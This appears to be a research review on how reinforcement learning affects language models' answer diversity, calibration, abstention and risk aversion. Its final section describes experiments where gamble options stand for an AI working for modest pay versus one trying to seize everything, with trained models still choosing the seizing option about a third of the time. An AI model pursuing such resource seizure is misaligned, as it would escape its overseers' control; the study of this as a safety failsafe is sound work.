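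The two results are compatible because a method for solving a mathematics problem is a much broader category than a particular colouring of a graph. A model can settle on one colouring and still be able to colour graphs in general.

Leading commercial models also concentrate their responses on a few solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight responses to each of 128 graph-colouring problems, and all 1,024 were right, but the eight responses to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Even 512 responses to each Python problem produced only one to four different solutions, out of several hundred. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare these models with versions from before reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show what caused the concentration. They found that combining responses from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone.

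### Does training narrow what a model can do?

Pass@k for large k is the usual test because it counts right answers that a model gives only rarely. If training lowers the probability of a right answer from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 attempts falls from 73 percent to about 1 percent.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly makes models quicker to find solutions they could already reach, and can reduce the share of problems they solve when given many attempts. Fan's results fit the first finding. After 150 steps of GRPO, the share of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt (pass@1) had risen from 0.39 to 0.51, while the share it solved within 16 attempts (pass@16) remained at 0.836. The agents that Li and colleagues trained on business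 tasks likewise became more consistent but passed few new tasks.

Other experiments found wider coverage after training. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, GRPO raised pass@32 on mathematics by seven points. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised pass@64 on five mathematics tests from 68.4 to 74.4 percent. On two tests outside mathematics, average pass@64 fell from 55.3 to 53.2 percent. The instruction-following score fell from 80.5 to 72.9 percent, while the programming score rose from 30.1 to 33.5 percent even though the model had trained only on mathematics.

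Differences in the starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. A model that hasn't learned to present its answer in the required form fails many problems it could solve, and training corrects this quickly. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 36 percent on a mathematics test, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 49 percent. This looks more like a problem of format than of ability. Small tests also add noise. Two of the mathematics tests in these studies have only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

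Entropy is a poor guide to single-attempt accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six algorithms and found no stable relation between the algorithms' rankings by entropy and by score. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. On the same mathematics test, its single-attempt accuracy ended only 2.8 points below GRPO's for the smaller model and 0.8 points below for the larger one.

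GTPO did worse when the models had many attempts. Its pass@64 was 85.6 percent for the smaller model and 89.6 percent for the larger, compared with 93.0 percent for GRPO at both sizes. Park and colleagues found a similar contrast across 15 settings of one algorithm, where entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy. Entropy is still an imperfect guide to pass@k, since another algorithm tested by Yu and colleagues finished with some of the lowest entropy but slightly better pass@64 than GRPO. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once at each model size, so the small differences may be due to chance.

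When a model loses entropy may matter more than how much it has left at the end of training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that models which kept more entropy throughout training tended to score higher, while differences only in the last steps had little effect. The pattern was stronger in tasks that involved operating simulated apps than in competition mathematics. The researchers suggest this is because the models had already trained heavily on mathematics and had little left to discover there.

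They also trained models on one of these two kinds of task and then on the other. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did significantly worse in the second stage than models that had kept it, so a low-entropy policy can be good at its current task and still be a poor starting point for learning the next one.

### When accuracy itself collapses

In some runs, accuracy improves for a long time and then suddenly falls. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed this with five training recipes and two model families. They treat responses as one strategy if a training step raises or lowers their probabilities together, and prove that, under certain conditions, common algorithms make the model concentrate on one strategy per question. They argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain good accuracy, so this concentration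 eventually destroys its accuracy.

The second step of this argument can't hold in general, since a policy that always used one working method for each question would have perfect accuracy. Concentrating on a poor method, or on one that stops working as the network changes, would be harmful. In the proposed remedy, a separate model suggests several methods for each training question, and a penalty stops any of them from getting too far ahead of the others. This remedy beat the other training methods by up to 13.4 percentage points, which gives some support to the idea that variety helps.

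Accuracy can also collapse for other reasons. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required form fell from 95 to 1 percent. Almost every response then failed, so the algorithm had no differences in reward to learn from.

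### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to change the clipping limits. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a rewarded token that started at 1 percent gets no further push after it reaches 1.2 percent. A token that started at 90 percent cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 108 percent. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises entropy by keeping rare tokens from being pushed down too far.

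Park and colleagues removed each limit in turn while training a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran each version three times. Without the upper limit, average pass@32 on four mathematics tests rose from 53.5 to 58.5 percent and average accuracy barely changed. Without the lower limit, pass@32 fell to 50.2 percent, but this drop was within the variation between runs.

Clip-Cov, one of two methods by Cui and colleagues, leaves a few tokens out of each update, chosen at random from those that contribute most to the covariance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original setting as 0.02 percent of all tokens. The other method, KL-Cov, keeps the high-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes in their probabilities from the earlier policy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide in the documentation of a training library, reports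 average scores on seven mathematics tests. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 percent with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only about two points.

Jin and colleagues compared many remedies on one model. Average accuracy and the first pass@64 column cover mathematics, and the last column covers programming and instruction following.

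| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64, mathematics | pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Entropy bonus that switches on and off | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
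| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Ignoring some rewarded tokens at random | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 51.9% |

Final entropy varies thirtyfold among the trained models, but average accuracy varies by less than two points. The remedies raised pass@64 in mathematics by about two to five points over GRPO with four updates per batch. GRPO with one update per batch achieved much of the same gain without any of them. None of the remedies restored the original pass@64 on other tasks. Leaving out rewarded tokens at random matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy, so careful targeting may matter less than the theory suggests. Clip-Cov did better on pass@64, however.

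Clip-Cov does not offer complete protection either, since the run that fell to 0.2 percent accuracy was using it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it, and that low entropy sometimes accompanied useful improvement.

Methods that encourage variety among correct answers address the takeover more directly. Lochab and colleagues give rarer correct answers more weight and more common ones less, keeping the total weight unchanged. Across three models, this raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. In the same tests, KL-Cov raised pass@64 by about two points for two models and lowered it slightly for the third.

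d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every distinct solution that a model finds and keep training on all of them equally, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. This raised both accuracy and variety across their five sets of problems. Like inverse probability scaling, it works only where a trainer can tell distinct solutions apart.

Petrenko and colleagues instead adjust the reward for each token, raising it if the token was unlikely and lowering it if the token was likely. A controller doubles the adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. The method beat the version of GRPO it was built on, but a simpler algorithm that used each batch for a single update scored best on the app-using tasks.

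They also found that some apparent collapse came from rounding. Common training software stores probabilities with so few digits that the measured change in a token's probability is too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early, which lowers entropy. When they used more precise numbers, entropy rose rapidly in an algorithm where it had been collapsing. A software fault may therefore have caused some of the collapses reported earlier.

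### Collapse without survival selection

All of these runs rewarded average success. A model that failed a question stayed in training, and no run required it to pass every question in a series. Entropy collapse is therefore not evidence of what selection for surviving every round does, even though someone might expect such selection to also produce a policy that nearly always acts the same way.

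Entropy can collapse without a meaningful reward. Park and colleagues assigned rewards at random when training models from three families, and entropy still fell under the usual clipping limits. In an untrained network, whose choices were close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. Ba and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with evolution strategies showed that the training procedure also matters.

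So far, we can only predict what a reward for passing every round would add. On a single question, the mean, the logarithm and pass^k all increase with p, the chance of a right answer, and none depends on which right answer the model gives. In an idealised model where each question has its own parameters, all three would move the policy along the same path at different speeds, and none would reverse its concentration on one right answer.

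A trainer who needs unbroken success would, however, have a reason to keep raising p. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than one percentage point to average accuracy, but it raises the chance of 100 successes in a row from 37 to 99 percent. In the earlier example based on the equation by Sinha and colleagues, one right answer was about 14 times as common as another by the time the policy was right 99 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, the same calculation makes it about 130 times as common, so the extra reliability would further reduce the variety of answers.

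Across questions, the predicted effect on entropy depends on how "every round" is defined. Pass^k gives most weight to questions that the model usually gets right, where reinforcement favours tokens that are already likely and entropy falls. It gives almost no weight to questions where the model rarely gives the right answer and usually gives the same wrong one, where reinforcement would at first raise entropy. Training on pass^k should therefore speed up collapse. The logarithm of the product gives those weak questions the most weight, so training on it should slow collapse early on. An experiment could test both predictions by training copies of the same model on each criterion and comparing the variety of their right answers, first when the copies have reached the same accuracy on each question and again at the end of training.

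## Overconfidence in policies that survive selection

A language model that nearly always gives the same answer may look sure of itself, but low entropy alone doesn't make a policy overconfident. People use the word for three different problems:

- A policy states more confidence than its accuracy justifies.
- A policy answers when it would do better to abstain, whatever confidence it states.
- A policy's clean record leads people to overestimate its reliability, even if the policy states no confidence at all.

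Selecting only policies that survive every round almost automatically produces clean records that are misleading. Whether it also favours inflated confidence or rash answers depends on what the rounds reward and penalise.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose 1,000 policies each pass a round with probability 0.8, independently of one another. After ten rounds, about 107 of them have a perfect record. These survivors are no better than the rest, because all the policies were equally good to begin with, and each survivor still has a 20 percent chance of failing the next round.

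Now suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 policies, half pass each round with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.8. After ten rounds, about 299 of the better policies and 54 of the worse ones remain. Selection has improved the pool, since the survivors pass the next round about 93 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for the original pool. But every survivor has a perfect record, and only about 52 percent of them would pass ten more rounds. A policy that judged its reliability by its own record would overestimate it, as would an outside observer who relied on that record.

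If a policy has passed n independent rounds without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. A policy with failure rate f passes all n rounds with probability (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5 percent when f is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Rounds without a failure | 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
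| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 231 business tasks in all 20 of Li and colleagues' runs. For each task taken alone, 20 straight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

The rule assumes that the evaluator picked the policy before seeing its record. If 1,000 policies all failed 30 percent of rounds, about 28 would pass ten in a row, and the exact limit of 25.9 percent would be too low for all of them. To be 95 percent sure that no policy with a failure rate above the limit has survived from a pool of 1,000, an evaluator needs a limit of about 10/n for a long series of n rounds, and 63 percent for a series of ten. The easiest remedy is to test the survivors on new rounds and ignore the old ones.

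A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when copies of a model share a risk. Suppose 1,000 copies work for ten days without a serious failure. If the copies fail independently, this counts as 10,000 clean days of work, and the upper limit on each copy's daily probability of failure is 0.03 percent. But if the main danger is an event that triggers the same flaw in every copy, the developer has observed only ten days on which it could have happened. The upper limit on the event's daily probability is then 26 percent, and adding more copies would not lower it.

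### Scoring decides when to abstain

A policy that can decline a question has to decide when answering is worth the risk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that always guesses when unsure will, on average, outscore one that knows the same things but abstains. In one of the paper's examples, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

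Confident guessing begins in pretraining, before any test. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a newly pretrained model's error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Test scoring therefore explains why confident guessing persists better than why it begins.

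When abstaining counts as failure, a policy that guesses whenever it is unsure gets the best average score. The same policy is best when survival requires success in every round, because a single "I don't know" ends the series, while even a wild guess leaves some chance of surviving.

If wrong answers eliminate a policy but abstaining does not, the best policy answers only when it is certain, like the seed that always stays dormant. Such a policy would be useless, so a practical test also has to require some right answers. Suppose a policy must get at least five of ten questions right, and its chance of being right is 0.95 on five of them and 0.6 on the other five.

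| Effect of an error | Answer the surest five | Answer all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the series | 77% | 6% |
| None | 77% | 99.6% |

In both rows, a policy that answers all ten questions may have exact estimates of its chance of being right on each, but answering everything is reckless in the first row and sensible in the second. If the test required six right answers and errors were still fatal, the best policy would have to answer one of the harder questions and would survive 46 percent of the time.

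Scoring by points instead of survival gives a simple threshold for answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and abstaining earns nothing, a policy should answer when its chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With a penalty of 8 points, it needs to be at least 89 percent sure.

Even models that are told the scoring rule may not follow it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* describes an experiment in which three leading models from 2024 answered graduate-level science questions under stated rewards and penalties. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models should have declined every question, but they declined only 6 to 42 percent of them. When the task was to pick one of four boxes under the same scoring, they declined at least 93 percent of the time. The researchers found an expected-value calculation in four of the 100 science responses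 they checked, compared with 95 of 100 for the boxes. The models could do the calculation but rarely did it while solving another problem. Newer models may well do better.

### Can evolution favour overconfidence?

In 2011, Johnson and Fowler proposed an evolutionary model in which overestimating one's own strength can be an advantage. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, explain how it works. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger.

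Let r be the value of the resource, c the cost of a fight, s the chance that the opponent also claims, and w the chance of winning if there is a fight. Claiming is then worth

(1 − s)r + s(wr − c)

on average, and not claiming is worth zero. Suppose r is 10, s is 0.7, and an individual would win only 40 percent of fights. If a fight costs 2, claiming is worth 4.4, mostly because the opponent sometimes backs down. An individual with an accurate view of its strength would not claim, because it would know that it is probably weaker. One that overestimated its strength would claim and do better.

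If fights are very harmful, underconfidence helps instead. When the harm from a fight is 10, an individual that would win 55 percent of fights loses 0.15 on average by claiming, so it would do better to believe it is the weaker of the two, even though it is probably the stronger. Selection in the model therefore favours overconfidence only when the resource is valuable compared with the harm from fighting, and it can also produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals. If everyone could judge strength perfectly, the simple rule would work without any bias.

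*Overconfidence is universal?* points out that the model has two possible outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether humans evolved to be overconfident. Johnson and Fowler speculated that rewards were high enough, relative to costs, for overconfidence to evolve in humans. In the article's experiments on four populations, overconfidence varied with the subject, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives.

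Another objection is that the model explains bold behaviour better than it explains false beliefs. Van Veelen and Nowak note that an individual with accurate beliefs could behave in the same way by taking account of the chance that its opponent will back down. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. An individual that overrates its strength and therefore claims the right number of resources has a cognitive bias but no outcome bias.

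A false belief can improve how someone bets. The cautious bettor from the section on the Kelly rule staked only 10 percent on a 60/40 coin. If that bettor wrongly believed the coin won 69 percent of the time, they would choose the Kelly stake of 20 percent. The bold bettor would choose the same stake if they believed the coin won only 55 percent of the time. Selection for long-run growth could therefore favour overconfidence in cautious bettors and underconfidence in bold ones. It would favour accurate beliefs in bettors with logarithmic utility.

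Which bias helps also depends on which mistake does more harm. Johnson (2013) gives the example of people who sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks, which can be deadly. Here it helps to exaggerate danger. By contrast, *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) found that in simulated wars, overconfident states came to predominate over unbiased and underconfident ones, even though overconfidence makes wars more frequent and more damaging.

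Van Veelen and Nowak suggest that overconfidence can also survive when selection keeps only the top performers. People who overrate their skill at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be among those who played a lot. If 10,000 people each bet on red ten times at a wheel with one zero, about seven of them win every bet and finish ahead of everyone who didn't play. If a single losing bet eliminated a person, those seven would survive along with everyone who never played, but nearly all the overconfident players would be gone.

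The contest over a resource changes in a similar way when individuals must survive every round. If losing a fight is fatal and going without the resource is harmless, the safest individuals never claim it, so selection favours extreme underconfidence. If going without is fatal, every individual must claim the resource every time, however weak it is, and overestimating its strength would help it do so.

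### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A test that checks only the answer gives the same result whether a model's stated confidence is 50 or 100 percent. Selecting models that pass such a test in every round would not directly favour or penalise overconfidence, though their confidence could still change as a side effect of other changes.

Experiments on language models have mostly measured overconfidence as a side effect of average-reward training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. They report that its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The trained model solved only about 42 percent of those problems, so it must have been highly confident in many wrong answers.

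The result depends on how one measures confidence. A common method multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, object that this product measures how likely the model was to write that text, not how likely the answer is to be right. The product therefore tends to rise when policy entropy falls. Ma and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The table shows their averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Excess confidence counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy.

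| Confidence measure | Excess confidence before GRPO | Excess confidence after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Stated by the model | 0.426 | 0.363 |

Overconfidence fell during training, mainly because accuracy rose from 46 to 57 percent. But stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 61 percent of the time, counting ties as half. After training, this fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance.

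The published figures are not fully consistent. An average confidence of 0.98 with 42 percent accuracy would imply a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of at least 0.55, but Ma and colleagues report 0.37 for token probabilities on those problems. The finding that token-based confidence increased is therefore more reliable than the reported size of the increase.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on questions that normally require information from two paragraphs, but removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7 to 63.0 percent and lowered the calibration error of the model's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that reported almost complete confidence in every answer would have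 an error of about 0.37 at that accuracy. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Training seems to have made the model more confident everywhere but more accurate only on the kind of question it was trained on.

Refusals can fall without such an increase in calibration error. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions different models left unanswered. They measured calibration error on the questions that all models of the same size or family had attempted.

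| Model | Questions left unanswered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 0.598 |
| 14B, trained on examples of reasoning | 102 | 0.692 |
| 14B, trained by reinforcement | 103 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 0.591 |
| 32B, trained on examples of reasoning | 76 | 0.640 |
| 32B, trained by reinforcement | 63 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement | 81 | 0.317 |

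Tu and colleagues say that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, but their comparison does not isolate reinforcement as the cause, because imitating examples of reasoning was enough to remove almost all refusals in the two Qwen sizes. One plausible reason is that such examples nearly always end in an answer, so a model that imitates them rarely practises refusing. DeepSeek-R1 answered far more questions than DeepSeek-V3, yet it was better calibrated and less overconfident on the questions that both attempted.

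### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, RLCR, asks the model for a confidence q along with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. Because the squared difference is a proper scoring rule, the model maximizes its expected reward for a given answer by reporting the actual chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60 percent, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting complete certainty gives 0.20.

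Not every proper scoring rule would work. If the reward used the logarithmic score, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of 60 percent would earn −0.07 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0. The squared difference avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

Later methods train confidence differently. Ma and colleagues' DCPO rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, so that the confidence's accuracy affects only the training of the words that state it. Fan and colleagues' CREDO reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number, and training adjusts that probability directly. It also gives more weight in training to answers whose results were surprising given the model's confidence.

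| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing paragraphs | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Five mathematics sets | GRPO | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| | DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| Seven mathematics sets | GRPO | 70.6% | 0.20 |
| | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 |
| | DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 |
| | CREDO (one run) | 75.3% | 0.09 |

The first group comes from Damani and colleagues, the second from Ma and colleagues, and the third from Fan and colleagues. DCPO had the lowest calibration error in its designers' tests but the highest in a rival team's tests, so the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain. RLCR reduced calibration error in all three groups but lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points.

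In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR lowered accuracy on the two hardest sets of competition problems, from 40.0 to 32.8 percent on one and from 28.3 to 24.1 percent on the other. It raised accuracy on the three easier sets. They attribute the loss to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while the calibration term pushes confidence down.

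Another possible reason is the reward itself. If a model answers correctly with probability p and reports exactly that confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is also pass^2 for that question. An extra percentage point of success therefore raises the expected reward nine times as much at a success rate of 0.9 as at 0.1. RLCR maximises the average of this reward across questions, which favours those the model already gets right. In practice, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these weights, and nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

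A calibration reward may also have few low-confidence answers to reinforce at the start of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5 percent had a stated confidence below 0.5. If a model almost never states a confidence of 0.3, training can rarely reinforce it, even when it would be correct. In their run of RLCR, calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. They propose first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence.

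A low calibration error is not enough for a policy that must avoid mistakes. A model that is right 70 percent of the time can achieve a calibration error of zero by reporting 70 percent for every answer, but this would not show which answers to trust. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy when a model gives only the half of its mathematics answers in which it is most confident. With CREDO, 98.6 percent of those answers were right, compared with 92.7 percent after GRPO. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 75 percent with CREDO and 22 percent with GRPO.

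### Rewarding a safe fallback

A trainer can also reward abstention directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between them for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". A policy that maximises its average reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above c.

In practice, ordinary policy-gradient training often went wrong. In a maze where an agent could either look for the goal or return to a safe square for a fallback reward, the trained agent always returned to the safe square at every tested fallback reward of 0.3 or more, and almost never did at 0.1. This is probably because an agent that rarely reaches the goal at first earns more by retreating, so training reinforces retreating before the agent learns to solve the maze. Once it retreats nearly every time,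 it has almost no successes to learn from.

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward for each task with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

Summed over independent tasks, the first logarithm measures the chance of succeeding at all of them, and the second measures the chance of making no errors on any of them. The objective is therefore a compromise between the two survival rules discussed earlier, one that treats abstaining as failure and one that treats only errors as failure. This makes GracefulRL closer to survive-every-round selection than GRPO, RLCR or CREDO, although it still adjusts a single policy rather than eliminating policies that fail.

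The logarithms also affect when the policy should take a risk. Suppose a model would succeed at a task with probability s if it tried, and training can change only how often it tries. If s is at least c, the best policy always tries. If s is lower, setting the derivative to zero shows that it should try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s), so that its chance of an error is 1 − c. With c at 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of success, it would try one time in four. A policy that maximised the average reward would never try. The actual algorithm only approximates this objective, because it estimates the probabilities from a limited number of attempts.

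The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics at five levels of caution, each set by an instruction in the prompt. The model gave wrong answers to 79.1 percent of competition problems at the least cautious setting and 8.9 percent at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. But at least a third of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were still wrong. If any error were fatal, the model at that setting would survive ten such problems about 39 percent of the time, mostly by declining to answer.

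In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, caution also improved success. Stopping before solving the board, without having hit a mine, counted as the fallback.

| Fallback reward c | Solved the board | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines led the model to safer positions, from which it could solve more boards. Without a fallback reward, the model hit mines much more often in the second half of the game. A player who is unlikely to finish in time then gains nothing by staying safe, so the late errors may reflect the scoring more than any false belief about where the mines are. With a fallback reward of c = 0.5, the model was much less likely to hit a mine near the end of the game, including on the last turn.

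## Whether learned caution carries over to new and larger stakes

Suppose a delivery robot has completed many test trips without a crash. Its owner then offers it a choice between 40 tokens for certain and an even chance of 100 tokens or nothing. Nothing in its training resembled this choice. The robot's clean record has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different choices.

- The robot has a preference about outcomes. If it dislikes spread in general, it should take the sure 40 tokens, and it should keep choosing safely when the prizes are in another currency or a million times larger. It should still accept a gamble that is good enough.
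- The robot has a habit tied to its training situations, such as slowing down on wet corners. Its choice then depends on whether the offer happens to resemble those situations, so it could go either way.
- The robot has become a better driver. It should choose between the tokens as it would have done before training.

Selection cannot distinguish between these three explanations as long as they all produce the same trips. The closest experiments trained language models directly on gambles or on descriptions of a cautious character, rather than selecting policies for surviving every round. They can therefore show whether training can produce general caution, but not whether this kind of selection does.

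### From $100 to astronomical stakes

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested whether its caution extended to prizes many orders of magnitude larger.

Their target was constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which an agent's utility from wealth w is 1 − e^(−αw), with α set at 0.01 per dollar. Such an agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would rather have a sure $40. But it would turn down a sure $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600, which it values at about $138. Its choices don't depend on how much money it already has, so a trainer can work out the right answer from the gamble alone.

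In each question, one option has a fairly high chance of a moderate prize in imaginary money, and another has a lower chance of a far larger prize. Zhang and colleagues call these options Cooperate and Rebel because they represent an AI that works for modest pay and one that tries to seize everything, but the questions describe them only as sums and probabilities. Questions with the largest sums include an instruction to treat dollars as a stand-in for resources, because model responses otherwise included objections that the sums far exceed the world economy.

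The researchers tried five methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked answers that calculate the utility of each option. Tie training does the same but includes questions in which two or three options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one risk-averse and one risk-neutral, and makes the risk-averse answer more likely relative to the other. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it answers. The fifth method trains a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them.

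| Method | Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The reward model scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of pairs, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. A workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different figures of 65, 67 and 46 percent for the first three methods in the table. It also reports that activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

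Even the best of these models chose Rebel about a third of the time at astronomical stakes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. As with ordinary tasks, the danger depends on how the failures are distributed across situations. A model that always cooperates in 70 percent of situations could operate for years before it met one in which it rebels.

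A model can answer a high-stakes question correctly without having the preference the answer suggests. One test question gives the model a balance of $70,000 and a choice between an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000. If it doesn't win, it loses the whole balance. The average gain is about $14,000 with the smaller prize and $679,000 with the larger. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 picks the smaller prize, because losing $70,000 is so bad for it that only the probability of losing matters. A model that had just learned to pick the option less likely to lose would give the same answer.

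### Changing the form of the question

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated three of these methods on four newer models and then altered the test questions. In one version, the model divided a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. Models trained on gambles often answered in their training template and staked the entire budget on the gamble. This looks much more like a habit than a preference, because an agent that disliked risk would avoid it even without a menu.

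Dhoot and colleagues also tried a training method without menus. They wrote a description of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and put it in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. They then trained the model, without the description, to imitate that copy's answers to 960 everyday problems involving uncertainty, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one.

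The table shows how often each model chose the CARA option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The figures for trained models are for the best of 12 descriptions, chosen by their scores on these same questions, so they make the results look slightly better than they are.

| Model | Before training | After character training | With the description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
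| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
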